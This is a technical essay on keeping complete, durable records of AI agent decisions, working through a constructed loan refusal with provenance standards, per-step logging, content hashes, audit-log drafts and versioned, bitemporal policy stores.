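Explanations added only when readers start to need them often come too late. CCSDS notes that much of the supporting information is easier to get, or available only, when someone produces the original. A supplier may not be able to say in 2027 what its field meant in 2026. The lender therefore has to write for a reader who knows less than any of its current staff.

Two shortcuts can leave a record without the definitions it needs. The first is to rely on the software that displays the data. The lender's dashboard may label the column "net monthly income", but that label defines the data only as long as the lender keeps the dashboard. CCSDS advises collecting the definitions even when such software exists, because working software is harder to preserve than text. The second is to point to a supplier's documentation. OAIS lets one archive rely on another for material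 it chooses not to hold, but CCSDS calls for a formal basis for this, including a duty to communicate policy changes that might affect the arrangement, and a link to a web page provides neither.

The third edition also adds a requirement that an archive set specific, achievable and measurable preservation objectives, so that it can test whether all this has worked. For the constructed loan, one objective could be that a credit specialist from another firm, given only the package, can identify the clause of C-12 that led to the refusal and recalculate the ratio of repayments to income. The lender should store the expected answer with the package, because CCSDS suggests comparing later results with ones generated earlier. It could then test a few old decisions each year, before any of them ends up in court.

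### The record's own history

PREMIS, a dictionary of preservation metadata that the Library of Congress maintains, defines fields for many of these ideas that software can fill in. It describes four kinds of thing. Objects are the files and other items in the archive. Events are actions that affect them, such as checking a checksum or converting a format. Agents are the people, organisations and programs that carry out those actions. Rights are the permissions that apply.

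A PREMIS event usually describes what happened to a file rather than the business the file documents. If the lender moves its records to a new database in January 2027, a PREMIS event can record the type of event, the date, the program that did the copying, the outcome and the objects affected. If a reader later finds that a tool's reply is missing, this history can help establish whether the harness never captured it or the move lost it. The cause determines whether the reader should doubt other records from the same harness or whatever else the lender moved that day. An agent's record therefore needs a history of the record itself as well as a history of the decision.

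### The loan decision as a provenance graph

PROV, from the web standards body W3C, is the most useful standard for the history of the decision. W3C's *PROV-O* (2013) defines three basic classes. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a figure. An activity takes place over time and can use and generate entities. An agent bears responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. Because this sense of "agent" is much broader than "AI agent", the AI system in the constructed example below is called "the lending system".

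The relations between these classes have names that read almost like sentences. The constructed decision needs only a few:

- The income lookup *used* the applicant's details.
- The income reply *wasGeneratedBy* the income lookup.
- The assessment *used* the application, the income reply and the system's instructions.
- The result "declined" *wasGeneratedBy* the assessment.
- The assessment *wasAssociatedWith* the lending system, and in that association the system *hadPlan* C-12 version 3.
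- The lending system *actedOnBehalfOf* the lender.

A reader in September 2027 can trace "declined" back to the assessment, then to everything the assessment used, and from the income reply to the lookup that fetched it. They can also trace responsibility up to the lender. The short entry contains several of the same items, but not these links.

In a PROV graph, the rule is recorded as a plan, which PROV defines as a set of steps that an agent intends to follow to reach a goal. W3C's *Prov Mappings*, a working-group page, attaches the plan to the link between the activity and the agent and marks it as optional, so a graph can be valid with no rule in it. PROV also provides little detail about what a plan contains. LinkML's *Slot*, a documentation page for the *hadPlan* property, puts plan specifications out of scope, and *Semantic Modelling of Plans and Execution Traces of IoT Systems* finds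 that PROV can document what a system did but lacks detailed descriptions of important aspects of plans. A lender that adopts PROV should make *hadPlan* compulsory in its own format and store the text of the rule.

It should also record the rule text the model actually received as something the assessment *used*. *HadPlan* identifies the rule the system was relying on, and *used* identifies the text it received. If the harness had loaded version 2 by mistake, the two would differ, and a reader could spot the error without rerunning anything.

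PROV handles versions well. In W3C's example, the first version of a blog post contains a spelling mistake and is replaced after ten minutes. The graph records that version as a separate entity, with its text, when it was created and when it stopped being valid. Version 3 of C-12 could be recorded the same way, with version 4 linked to it by *wasRevisionOf*.

The links work only if their identifiers are correct. In W3C's first worked example, a data analyst called Derek acts on behalf of a newspaper, but the code for that link spells the newspaper's identifier "natonal", while the newspaper's own entry has "national". A person would read past the typo, but a program would treat the two spellings as different organisations, and the chain of responsibility would end at an organisation with no other information in the graph. Software should check on the day of the decision that every identifier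 in the decision record leads to a stored item, while someone can still fix any errors.

### Adding model calls and tool calls

PROV has no special terms for prompts or models, but *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It makes an AI agent a type of PROV agent and treats each tool run and each model call as an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a particular model, and generates a response. The model's entry holds its name, provider, temperature and other settings. A tool run that depends on a model's output links to that call through *wasInformedBy*, PROV's relation for one activity that used something another produced.

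This lets us split the single "assessment" in the constructed graph into its steps. The first model call produces a request for the applicant's income, and that request informs the lookup. The reply becomes part of the prompt for the second model call, which generates the refusal. If the lookup had run twice, as in the case where the harness keeps only the second reply, a complete graph would contain both runs and show which reply the second prompt included.

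Souza and colleagues built the system for agent workflows in general and evaluated it using the case of a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A physics model evaluates the options for each layer, and an agent that calls GPT-4o chooses between them. Each choice feeds into the next, so one error can spread through the whole part. The team showed that users could trace a choice back to the first sensor reading, retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising choice, and follow a bad value forward to everything it had affected. If the income supplier admitted to an error on 6 March, a lender could use the same forward search to find every application that had used the faulty data.

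The evaluation is preliminary. The queries ran on a workflow that imitates the printer's, which was still under development. The team reports no measurements of how much the software missed or how much it slowed the agent. Developers have to mark each tool and route each model call through a wrapper, and a call that bypasses the wrapper leaves no model-call entry in the graph.

PROV-AGENT also has gaps that matter more for a lender than for a laboratory. The implementation records only an identifier and a name for the agent. The design allows the model and tool versions to be recorded but doesn't require it. It adds no class for a policy or an approval, although PROV's own plan and delegation relations remain available. A lender could adopt PROV-AGENT in full and produce a detailed graph of the constructed refusal that omitted C-12, unless the rule happened to be in the prompt.

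### Paradata

Archivists call information about how a record came about "paradata". *Tracking the Functions of AI as Paradata & Pursuing Archival Accountability* (Davet, Hamidzadeh and colleagues, 2022) brought the word into archival work from social science and digital heritage. The paper defines it as information about the procedures and tools used to create and process information resources, and about the people who carry out those procedures. Once someone has used metadata to find and read the refusal, paradata helps them understand how the lender arrived at it.

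By 2025, InterPARES Trust AI, the programme's current phase, had expanded its working definition to include information about "the operation of the tools and the execution of the procedures". This is a substantial change for agents because a design document and a staff manual could satisfy much of the 2022 wording, while the newer wording also calls for evidence of what the system did on a given occasion.

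Some of Duranti's examples describe the system in general, such as its code, training data and upgrade history. Others describe its operation: inputs, settings, the intermediate data behind a decision, notices that control passed to a person, and the actions that followed. For the constructed loan, the operational part would include the income reply, the temperature setting, the model's request for the lookup and any referral to an employee. Duranti stresses that the crucial information lies more in the relations between data points than in any single one, which is the same idea as the archival bond.

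The presentation recommends a mixture of continuous, sampled and event-based recording. Sampling is enough for monitoring a system's general performance but not for recording individual decisions, because any applicant may later complain.

Duranti also distinguishes explaining an AI's output from accounting for its use. Research on explainable AI examines why a tool produced a certain output from certain inputs. Accountability also covers the people and organisations around the tool, and why they used it in that setting. Duranti adds that existing legal frameworks do not treat an AI system as an author responsible for its own acts. In *Positioning Paradata*, Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh describe AI as an unfamiliar non-human agency for which archives need new concepts. Until the law changes, every chain of responsibility in a decision record should end with a person or an organisation,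 so "Approved by: agent" is not enough to show who can answer for the refusal.

Lawmakers have not settled which paradata to keep. *Navigating accountability* (Cameron, Franks and colleagues, 2025) compared AI laws, regulations and frameworks from the EU, the UK, the US, Canada and Singapore. These texts clearly describe activities that imply a need for records, but it can be difficult to identify which documents would together provide sufficient evidence. The AI Act's logging article, for example, gives purposes for a credit system's logs but doesn't specify their contents. It may be a long time before the law provides a list of fields.

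### Large volumes and changing systems

Traditional archival practice depends on having something stable to preserve and an archivist who decides what is worth keeping, and AI agents meet neither condition.

In *Archives and AI*, Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues (2021) surveyed 53 works and concluded that the growing scale of digital records makes it less and less feasible for archivists to select records manually. Some of those works use machine learning instead, including a set of experiments in which researchers trained classifiers to imitate experts in picking out emails with business value. That approach is poorly suited to an agent's decisions, because a refusal that looks routine at the time may become the subject of a lawsuit a year later, even if nothing in it distinguished it from other refusals.

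Storage is a smaller obstacle than the time a person needs to look through the records. Suppose the hypothetical lender's agent makes 200,000 decisions a year, each involving three requests of 60,000 characters. That is 36 billion characters, or about 36 gigabytes of plain text, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Scanned documents would add to this, and data protection law limits how long the lender may keep the records. Because people's time is scarce, the organisation has to choose what to keep at the beginning of the process instead of the end. It decides in advance that every decision of a certain kind gets a full record, and the software applies this rule without judging individual cases.

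Records are harder to preserve when there is no stable object to keep. InterPARES researchers found this problem when they studied a digital twin, a virtual copy of buildings at Carleton University in Canada that draws on live sensor data. Duranti reports that many of its records were dynamic and therefore "not preservable as they are". The systems were connected, but each operator had authority only over its own part, and nobody governed the whole. An agent that combines a lender's rules, a developer's model and a supplier's income tool has much the same structure.

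According to the University of Pittsburgh's *New Open-Access Article* (2026), Frances Corry has shown that archival ideas shape how AI researchers document their datasets. Datasets are relatively easy to document because their makers can freeze a version and describe it once. Nobody can freeze a working agent just to archive it, but the lender can freeze the set of items that went into a decision at the moment the agent made it, so the record stays the same as the agent changes.

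With that adjustment, most of the older requirements carry over. Definitions, explicit links, unique identifiers and a history of custody are as useful for an agent's refusal as for a satellite's measurements. Selecting records after the event does not carry over, and neither does describing a system once and assuming the description will fit everything it produces. For example, a description of the constructed agent from January 2026 might have been wrong by 6 March.

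Freezing each decision separately would also store the same rule and instructions thousands of times. Under OAIS, many packages can instead point to one preserved copy of C-12 version 3. But if the lender loses that copy, every decision that relied on it becomes unclear.

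## Capturing the context of a decision when it is made

The harness may discard a decision's context as soon as the run ends, so an organisation has to save each item while the agent is working. Saving everything in one batch at the end is risky because, as Jarmak points out, a crash can erase records still in memory, including those needed to explain the crash.

### What to store at each step

The table follows the order in which a typical run produces the evidence.

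| Step | What to store | Question that has no answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request and authority | The request as it arrived; who or what started the run; the agent's permission, with its limits and dates | Could the agent decide this case alone? |
| 2. Assembled instructions | The final text sent to the model, in order, including any policy text and memories | Which rule did the model actually receive? |
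| 3. Retrieved data | The documents and figures themselves, with their source and time | What information about the applicant did the decision rest on? |
| 4. Tool definitions | Name, supplier, version, full schema and the meaning of each field | What does "income: 2450" mean? |
| 5. Model call and settings | The identifiers requested and reported; the settings; the whole response and why it ended | Which model produced the refusal, and did it finish its answer? |
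| 6. Tool arguments and results | The arguments, the complete reply and the status of every attempt | Did the error start with the model or with the tool? |
| 7. Approval | Who or what approved, on what material and when | Did a person take part in the decision? |
| 8. Action taken | The change made, the notice sent and the receiving system's confirmation | Did the refusal take effect, and when? |

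Steps 5 and 6 repeat each time the model calls another tool. The harness usually loads some data, such as the application form, before the first model call and gets the rest through tools. Each entry needs a step number as well as the decision's identifier, so that a reader can tell which replies the model had received when it produced its answer.

### The request and the agent's authority

In the constructed loan example, the record needs evidence of both the applicant's request and the authority the lender gave the agent to decide on it. The lender should copy the application as it arrived, since staff may later correct the version in the loan system. It should also keep the document that authorized the agent to decline applications, including any limit on the amount, the dates the authorization covered and the name of the person who signed it.

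Many systems store only an agent's current permissions, so looking them up later may not show what the agent was allowed to do when it made a decision. Names cause a similar problem. Jarmak notes that a display name such as "coder" may refer to different models, sessions or sets of permissions over time, so the record has to link the name to a particular run and its configuration.

### The text the model received

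A harness often builds its instructions from templates and settings, so keeping the template is not enough. tianpan.co's *The Evidence Locker Your Agent Doesn't Keep*, a practitioner's essay, describes instructions that depended on a feature flag, a setting that switches part of the software on or off. The flag has changed twice since the decision, and the flag service doesn't keep old values, so nobody might be able to tell from the template what text it produced that day. The lender should save the final text, after the harness has filled in every variable.

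That text may include memories, which are facts about a user that an agent carries over from earlier conversations. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, measured the effect of one memory using TRACE, Hagar's framework for changing one part of an agent at a time and recording what happens. In 3,000 trials, six models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, with the same ten search results available each time a question was asked. In some trials, the harness inserted a hidden one-line message just before the question, stating that the user liked to read a certain publisher. That publisher then appeared among the first three cited sources in 33 to 39 more answers out of every 100.

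A record of only the question and the search results would have been the same with or without the memory, so nobody could have used it to explain the difference. The experiment was about news sources, but a stray remark from an earlier conversation could reach a lender's agent in the same way.

TRACE saves the complete context before each model call, the request sent to the provider, and how the harness selected, worded and inserted each memory. It also records which extra files each session loaded. Pi, the open-source harness that TRACE runs on, normally loads any instruction files and extensions it finds on the machine, so a lender that saved only its official configuration could miss some of them.

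### Tool definitions and the meaning of their fields

A tool's schema is the formal part of its definition and gives each field's name and type. The schema for the hypothetical income tool might specify only that "income" is a number, so the lender also needs the supplier's definition of the field and the date the supplier confirmed it.

Comparing the stored definition with the current one will reveal any change in wording, but not a change in the calculation if the supplier leaves the description alone. Kim and Kang found that some real suppliers had changed a calculation without updating its description. As a simple precaution, the lender can query the tool every day about a fictional applicant with known pay, if the supplier allows test cases, and save the replies. If the answer jumps from 2,450 to 3,300 one morning, the lender knows when the meaning changed.

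### Which model answered

The provider may report a different model name from the one the harness requested. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common names for monitoring data, gives the example in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* of a request for "gpt-4" answered by "gpt-4-0613". A few months later, the short name may refer to a newer model. If the lender kept only that name, a reader would have to guess which model had produced the refusal. TRACE records both names because, as Hagar explains, the requested name may not correspond to a stable underlying model.

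The reported name is better evidence, but it is still only the provider's statement, which the lender can't check by inspecting the model. OpenTelemetry warns that a service using OpenAI's interface may pass requests on to models from other companies, so the record should also include the server's address. The provider's identifier for the response is worth keeping too, because the lender can quote it if it has to ask about the call later.

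The settings include the temperature and the maximum length of the answer. If the harness left a setting out, the record should show that it was omitted instead of giving a presumed value, because the provider's default would have applied and defaults can change. The record should also include the reason the model stopped, because an answer cut off at the length limit might lack a final sentence referring the application to an employee.

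### Tool calls, approvals and the final action

Jarmak recommends storing the arguments of each tool call, the environment it ran in, its start and finish times, any timeout, its side effects and links to its outputs. A status code alone can mislead, because a command may report failure after changing something.

Some systems also alter a call on its way to the tool. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a layer of software between an agent and its tools that allows, blocks or sanitises each interaction, or refers it to a person. Sanitising changes the content, for example by removing personal data or capping a number. Suppose the model in the constructed loan example had asked for 24 months of income and such a layer had cut this to three. The lender would need to keep both versions of the call, because a reader with only the model's version would blame the tool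 for ignoring the request, and a reader with only the tool's version would blame the model for asking for too little.

A lender should record whether each approval came from a person, a script or an earlier approval that covered a whole group of cases, because the word "approved" alone doesn't show that a person was involved. Luo and Leon-Garcia ran their prototype 150 times with a script that approved whatever came up for human review. Their audit trail recorded that the approvals were scripted. Without that detail, a later reader could easily have taken them for human decisions. If a person gave the approval, the lender should also record their role, what was on their screen and how long they spent on it, since a European applicant's right to an explanation may depend on whether the decision was solely automated.

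The last step is carrying out the decision, which is separate from the model's answer. An answer of "declined" has no effect until the loan system changes the application's status and the applicant gets a notice. In Jarmak's example, an agent decides to create a support ticket. The ticket service creates it, but the agent's software crashes before saving the reply. An investigator who sees only an unanswered request in the log can't tell whether the ticket exists, and a restart may create a second one. The lender should therefore log the instruction to the loan system, that system's confirmation and the saving of the confirmation as three separate events.

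### Snapshots, references and the cost of storage

References take much less space than snapshots, but they can fail in ways that are hard to notice. Many teams keep only the identifiers of the text passages that an agent retrieved, which tianpan.co estimates is fifty times cheaper than keeping the passages. When a team later rebuilds its search index, an identifier may lead to nothing or to a slightly different passage. Repeating the search will still return passages, but they may not be the ones the model received. The sample entry for retrieved documents in OpenTelemetry's list of attributes has the same weakness, since it contains identifiers such as "doc_123" and relevance scores but no text.

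A content hash avoids most of this trade-off. The software computes a hash of each item, using a function such as SHA-256, and stores the item once under that hash. Each decision record contains the hash instead of the item. If someone edits a rule, the new text gets a new hash and the old text stays in the store under the old one. A name such as "C-12 v3" doesn't protect the record in this way, because someone can attach it to different text.

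Suppose an organisation's agents make one million decisions a month. Each decision uses 80 KB of shared context, made up of the instructions, the rule and the tool definitions.

- With a full copy in every record, the shared context takes 1,000,000 × 80 KB = 80 GB a month.
- With one 32-byte hash per item, the records need 1,000,000 × 3 × 32 bytes = 96 MB a month, plus one copy of each version.

The hashes take up less than 1/800 of the space. Even if all three items changed every day, the stored versions would add only about 2.4 MB a month. Data about individual cases rarely repeats, so if each application and its tool replies came to 5 KB, storing them would add another 5 GB a month under either design.

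The saving depends on the shared text being identical down to the last character. If the harness inserts the applicant's name into the instructions, every decision produces a new hash and the store fills with near-duplicates. The software should store the fixed text and the inserted values separately, along with a hash of the complete request so that a reader can check that they have reassembled it correctly.

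Content hashes don't protect against deletion. Suppose the lender in the constructed example replaces version 3 of C-12 on 1 July 2026, and a clean-up program deletes any text that no new decision has used for twelve months. In September 2027 the record still contains the hash, but the text is gone from the store and nobody can reconstruct it from the hash. The lender may still find an old copy elsewhere, such as in an email attachment. If the attachment's hash matches, the lender knows it has exactly the text it stored in March 2026. If the record contained only the name "C-12 v3", the lender would have no hash to check the attachment against.

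Before deleting an item, the clean-up program should therefore check whether any surviving record refers to it. The lender should also avoid referring to whatever version is current, such as "the rulebook on the intranet". Jarmak rejects a similar reference to a software project's "current repository state" because that state will have changed by the time anyone reviews the decision.

### Observations, interpretations and gaps

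Logs often store a tool's reply and the model's comment on it as the same kind of message, but Jarmak argues for separating them. A tool's reply, a file's hash or a test result is an observation, while the model's statement of what it means is an interpretation. In the constructed loan example, "income: 2450" is an observation of what the tool returned, though not necessarily of what the applicant earned. "The applicant cannot afford this loan" is an interpretation. If both are in a field called "message", someone could later quote the interpretation as if the income supplier had reported it. The model's stated reasons and any comments that staff add during the dispute are also interpretations.

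Empty fields need just as much care. Jarmak lists three things that a missing field can mean: the event didn't happen, the software failed to record it, or an older version of the format recorded it differently. Jarmak also wants records to distinguish evidence that a policy withholds from evidence that nobody captured. An empty approval field in the loan record could mean that the agent needed no approval, that the logging failed or that the lender had removed an employee's name. An investigator would draw a very different conclusion from each, so the lender should replace blanks with explicit statuses:

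- **Not applicable:** the step did not occur, and the record gives the reason.
- **Withheld:** the evidence exists, but this reader may not see it. The record names the rule and whoever holds the evidence.
- **Not captured:** the software never saved the evidence.
- **Deleted:** the organisation once had the evidence and removed it on a stated date.

Each record should also include the version number of its own format, so that a reader knows which fields to expect.

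### What current formats require

An organisation can build on current proposals for a format, but none of them covers all eight steps. Several are Internet-Drafts, which are non-binding working documents of the IETF, a body that develops internet standards. Each draft expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes the most detailed log format of the group. Every record must have twelve fields, including the agent's identity and software version, the type of action, the outcome and a hash of the previous record. The model's identifier, the tool's version and the policy's identifier are optional, so a record could comply without identifying which model or rule the agent used. For privacy, the draft allows records to include hashes of inputs and outputs but not the originals. An organisation that wants to read the originals later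 has to keep them in a separate, linked system, because it can't recover them from the hashes.

In the worked example in Sharif's first version, from March 2026, an agent approves a payment of 500 pounds under "payment-policy-v3.2", with a confidence of 0.97. The records contain hashes of the agent's reasoning and the transfer details. A later reader would learn the amount, but not who received the money or what the policy required.

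The vocabulary could also mislead an investigator. In this format, an outcome of "denied" means a policy or authorisation check blocked the agent's action. A declined loan would most naturally be a decision of type "reject" with the outcome "success", because the agent completed its task. Searching the log for "denied" would miss the declined applicants.

The August version added a compulsory field showing whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. For high-risk systems under the AI Act, it requires a record of the permission before any action that changes an outside system, and a record of the result should follow. Records that follow the March version lack the new field, and neither version has a field to show which version of the format a record uses. The draft's references to other rules also need checking. It describes ISO/IEC 24970, the logging standard,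 as a standard for life-cycle processes, and it says the AI Act's logging duties start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them.

*Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) proposes recording each decision about whether an agent may act, including refusals. Most logs record only actions, so they contain nothing when an action doesn't happen. In the constructed loan example, the first record would show that the lender's software permitted the agent to decline the application. If the agent then crashed, that record would still show the unused permission. The paper also requires a record when a case enters any state that someone may later need to reason about, such as waiting for an employee's review. If the case then stalls, a reader can see where it stopped and who was responsible for it.

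Under B's proposal, each record, or the declaration that governs it, must disclose four things:

- what its signature attests, since signing a decision when it is made is stronger evidence than signing a database entry when someone retrieves it
- what establishes that the decision came before the action
- whether the software that decides can also block the action
- how any deadline was calculated

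The second disclosure matters because matching records from two systems show only that the systems agree about what happened, not that the permission came before the action. One remedy is to create a single-use code with the permission and require that code for the action to proceed. The proposal has no fields for the model, the instructions or the tool definitions, so a lender could use it only for steps 1, 7 and 8.

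IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* introduces the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a conceptual model of how to establish an agent's identity and permissions. When a user or another system delegates a task to an agent, audit trails should record the context of the delegation (IETF, 2026). An IETF working group has adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, so it has more backing than an individual's proposal. Another IETF draft outlines an architecture that would link intent, delegation, authorisation and execution across several systems.

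OpenTelemetry's conventions are mainly for monitoring. For a model call, they always require only the type of operation and the provider's name. They also require the requested model's name if it is available, and recommend recording the name of the model that responded. They omit instructions and messages by default, partly because these may contain personal data, and advise against recording tool definitions by default because of their size. Tool definitions can make up most of a request, as they do in Claude Code, so a default log could omit most of what the model received. Content hashes largely solve the size problem.

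| Item | Agent Audit Trail | Signed Decision Records | OpenTelemetry, for a model call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | Optional | No field | Requested name if available; reported name recommended |
| Text of the instructions | Prohibited; hash optional | No field | Off by default |
| Tool definition | Version optional | No field | Off by default; advised against |
| Tool arguments and results | Hashes required | No field | Off by default, within the messages |
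| Policy | Identifier optional | No field for its text | No field |
| Refused permission | Has an outcome value for it | Signed record required | No field |

OpenTelemetry has moved these conventions to a separate repository, which had no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to the software vendor TrueFoundry. Jarmak advises starting from this shared vocabulary and adding documented fields where the work requires them. For a lender, those fields would include the rule, the agent's authority and the approval. The lender should also keep a copy of whichever specification it follows. Sharif's and B's drafts both expire in February 2027, seven months before the constructed dispute.

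### A complete record for the constructed loan

The lender could have kept a record like this constructed example instead of its short entry. Codes such as "91c7…" stand for full hashes of items in the lender's store, and anything without a code is copied into the record.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Header | Decision 2026-03-06-0417; record format 1.2; written by the harness; times in UTC |
| Request | Application 88213, as received on 5 March 2026: 12,000 euros over 48 months, at 280 euros a month |
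| Authority | Mandate M-7, signed by the head of consumer credit and valid throughout 2026: the agent may decline applications of up to 15,000 euros without review (3be0…) |
| Instructions | Fixed text (a41f…); inserted values: date and application number; no memories; complete request (c62d…) |
| Rule | C-12 version 3, full text (91c7…): decline if total monthly repayments exceed 40% of monthly income |
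| Retrieved data | Credit register report, 10:14:01: existing repayments of 760 euros a month |
| Tool definition | Income lookup, version 2.3 (5d08…); "income" is average monthly pay after tax over the previous three months, in euros; supplier's confirmation dated 12 January 2026 |
| First model call | 10:14:03; requested "example-model", reported "example-model-2026-01-15"; temperature 0; ended with a call to the income tool |
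| Tool call | 10:14:05; applicant's reference number, unaltered in transit; one attempt, completed; observation: "income: 2450" |
| Second model call | 10:14:08; same identifiers and settings; ended normally; result: "declined"; interpretation: "repayments of 1,040 euros are 42.4% of income" |
| Approval | Not applicable: mandate M-7 allowed the agent to decline alone, and no employee reviewed the case |
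| Action | Loan system confirmed the status "declined" at 10:14:09; harness saved the confirmation at 10:14:10; letter 5520 went out at 10:20 (full text attached) |
| Gaps | Model's internal reasoning: not captured, because the provider doesn't return it. Name of a joint borrower in the register report: withheld from the applicant's copy under data protection law; the records team holds it |

A credit specialist from another firm can check this refusal without calling anyone at the lender. Existing repayments of 760 euros plus new ones of 280 euros come to 1,040 euros, which is 42.4% of the income of 2,450 euros and above the 40% limit. If the lender queried the income tool again in September 2027, the tool might report the same pay as 3,300 euros before tax. The ratio would then fall to 31.5%, and a refusal that was consistent with the original figures would look like a mistake. The stored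 definition shows what the tool's "income" figure measured, but the specialist still has to find out whether C-12 used the word in the same sense.

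## Recording which policy was in force and what its words meant

The lender's rule C-12 may have defined "income" more narrowly than the income tool did, and the lender may have changed that definition since.

### The constructed loan under two versions of the rule

In a variant of the constructed loan, the applicant has base pay of 2,400 euros a month and averages another 300 euros in overtime, both after tax. The new loan would add 290 euros a month to existing repayments of 700, for a total of 990. Rule C-12 caps the ratio of total repayments to income, but the lender changed both the cap and the definition of income between versions 3 and 5.

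| Rule the reader applies | Income | Repayments as a share of income | Cap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3, in use on 6 March 2026 | Base pay only: 2,400 euros | 990 / 2,400 = 41.25% | 40% | Declined |
| Version 5, in use in September 2027 | Base pay and overtime: 2,700 euros | 990 / 2,700 = 36.7% | 35% | Declined |
| Version 5's definition with version 3's cap | Base pay and overtime: 2,700 euros | 990 / 2,700 = 36.7% | 40% | Approved |

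The lender never had the rule in the last row, but a reader could easily apply it by accident. Suppose the decision record contains the 40% cap, but the definition of income is in a separate glossary that the lender overwrites with each amendment. In September 2027 the reader takes the cap from the record and the definition from the glossary, and wrongly concludes that the applicant should have got the loan. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the arithmetic is correct.

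The opposite mixture, version 3's definition with version 5's cap, gives the right result but the wrong margin. Under version 3, the applicant needed base pay of 990 / 0.40 = 2,475 euros, 75 euros more than they had. With version 5's 35% cap, the shortfall would appear to be 429 euros. That error matters because the EU's Court of Justice suggested that a lender might have to tell the applicant how far different data would have changed the outcome.

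The lender should therefore store the definition and the threshold in the same version of the rule. That version should also include anything else that can change the result, such as which debts count as repayments, how many months of overtime are averaged and what happens when the ratio is exactly 40%. If several rules share a glossary, each version of C-12 can include the content hash of the glossary edition it relies on.

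*Anumati* (2026), a proposed protocol for recording one agent's consent to another's terms, has a useful template for a versioned policy. Each policy document has a version number, a hash, an effective date, the version it replaces, its publisher, a list of clauses and a link to the text for human readers. Each clause is also labeled with the version that introduced it, so software can work out what changed. The hash covers the link but not the linked text, so the publisher could rewrite the text without changing the hash. A lender that adopts the template should hash the text as well.

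### Five places where policy can sit

C-12 is unlikely to be the only policy that bore on the refusal.

| Layer | In the constructed loan | Who can change it | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | C-12 version 3 | The lender's credit committee | Full text with its definitions, and its dates |
| Agent's instructions | "Apply C-12 to each application" | The lender's engineers and the harness's developer | The final text the model received |
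| Rules as code | A program that blocks any offer above the cap | The lender's engineers | The code itself and its revision |
| Provider's behaviour rules | The model provider's published guidelines | The provider | A dated copy |
| Exceptions | Waiver W-3: a 42% cap for existing customers until 31 March 2026 | The head of consumer credit | Scope, dates, and whether it applied to this case |

An agent's instructions can differ from the written policy because engineers often shorten a rule when they put it into the instructions. If the policy counts only base pay as income, the shortened rule "decline if repayments exceed 40% of income" omits that limit. A model given this version and a tool reply listing both base pay and overtime might reasonably add the two and approve the loan. An investigator would need both texts to see that the model followed its instructions and that the instructions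 misstated the rule.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes tracking an agent's instructions by registering a new version of the agent, under a new hash, and retiring the old one whenever its prompts or tools change. At the start of each task, a policy engine (a program that evaluates rules) compares the running agent's hash with the registered one. This would stop an engineer from quietly editing the instructions on a live system. The lender would still have to keep the text of retired versions.

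The provider's rules are harder to establish. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Some of these rules override a customer's own instructions. But the edition in force on the day of a decision is only a rough guide to the model that made it. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the text is usually written for up to three months ahead, and training may lag behind updates. A model in service on 6 March 2026 might therefore not have learned a rule that OpenAI had already published.

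The Model Spec also changes often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists an update on 18 August 2026 that added a section and removed outdated guidance. Ten weeks later, OpenAI announced a reorganisation around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that OpenAI keeps published versions in a public repository but doesn't announce every update in a blog post. A lender can save the current edition whenever it changes models. The provider's rules probably matter little to a simple ratio test, but they could affect how an agent handles an applicant who mentions a health problem or appears to be lying.

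Exceptions are the easiest layer to lose, because they may exist only in an email. At 41.25%, the constructed applicant was over the normal cap but under the 42% that waiver W-3 allowed for existing customers. If the applicant had been an existing customer, the refusal would have been wrong even though it followed C-12. The record should list the waivers in force that day and the reason none applied.

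### When a rule applied and when the system learned of it

Organisations sometimes backdate rule changes. Fowler (2005) illustrates the difficulty with a payroll example in *Temporal Patterns*. An employee earns $100 a day, and the company runs its payroll at that rate on 25 February. On 15 March it learns that the rate had risen to $211 on 15 February. The correct rate for 25 February is now $211, but the payment made that day was calculated at $100, and a tax authority might need to know that.

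Fowler therefore gives each fact two dates. Actual time is when something was true, and record time is when the system recorded it. Database specialists often call these valid time and transaction time, following Richard Snodgrass. A store that keeps both is called bitemporal.

A policy store needs both dates too. In the constructed example, suppose the lender adopts version 4 of C-12 on 1 July 2026. It raises the cap from 40% to 41%, still counting base pay only. The lender backdates the change to 1 March because its published terms had promised 41% since then. At the end of 2026 the store contains these rows:

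| Row | Version and cap | Applies from | Applies until | Entered | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Version 3, 40% | 1 January 2026 | No end date | 10 December 2025 | 1 July 2026 |
| B | Version 3, 40% | 1 January 2026 | 28 February 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Not replaced |
| C | Version 4, 41% | 1 March 2026 | No end date | 1 July 2026 | Not replaced |

The lender keeps row A after the amendment and adds only the date on which rows B and C replaced it. To find the cap the agent should have used on 6 March, a reader looks for rows that the lender had entered by then and not yet replaced. Only row A qualifies, so the cap was 40%. To find the cap the lender now accepts as correct for 6 March, the reader looks for the row covering that date that the lender has still not replaced. This is row C, which gives a cap of 41%.

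The constructed applicant's 41.25% fails under either version of the cap. But if the lender had refused another applicant on the same day at 40.6%, it would owe that applicant a fresh decision, even though the agent applied its rule correctly. If the store kept only the dates on which each version applied, it would show a 41% cap for 6 March, and an investigator might spend weeks looking for a fault in the agent. Nobody would notice that the lender owed the second applicant a fresh decision if the store kept only the dates of entry.

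Fowler notes that an ordinary log of changes can handle both kinds of time if every entry has both dates, and that updates are simpler than they look because nobody needs to backdate record time. Fowler also suggests that keeping a detailed trace of the calculation is often a better way to explain an old bill than building a full bitemporal database. A complete decision record is such a trace and is enough to explain one refusal, but the lender also needs the dated rows to find every applicant the backdated change affected.

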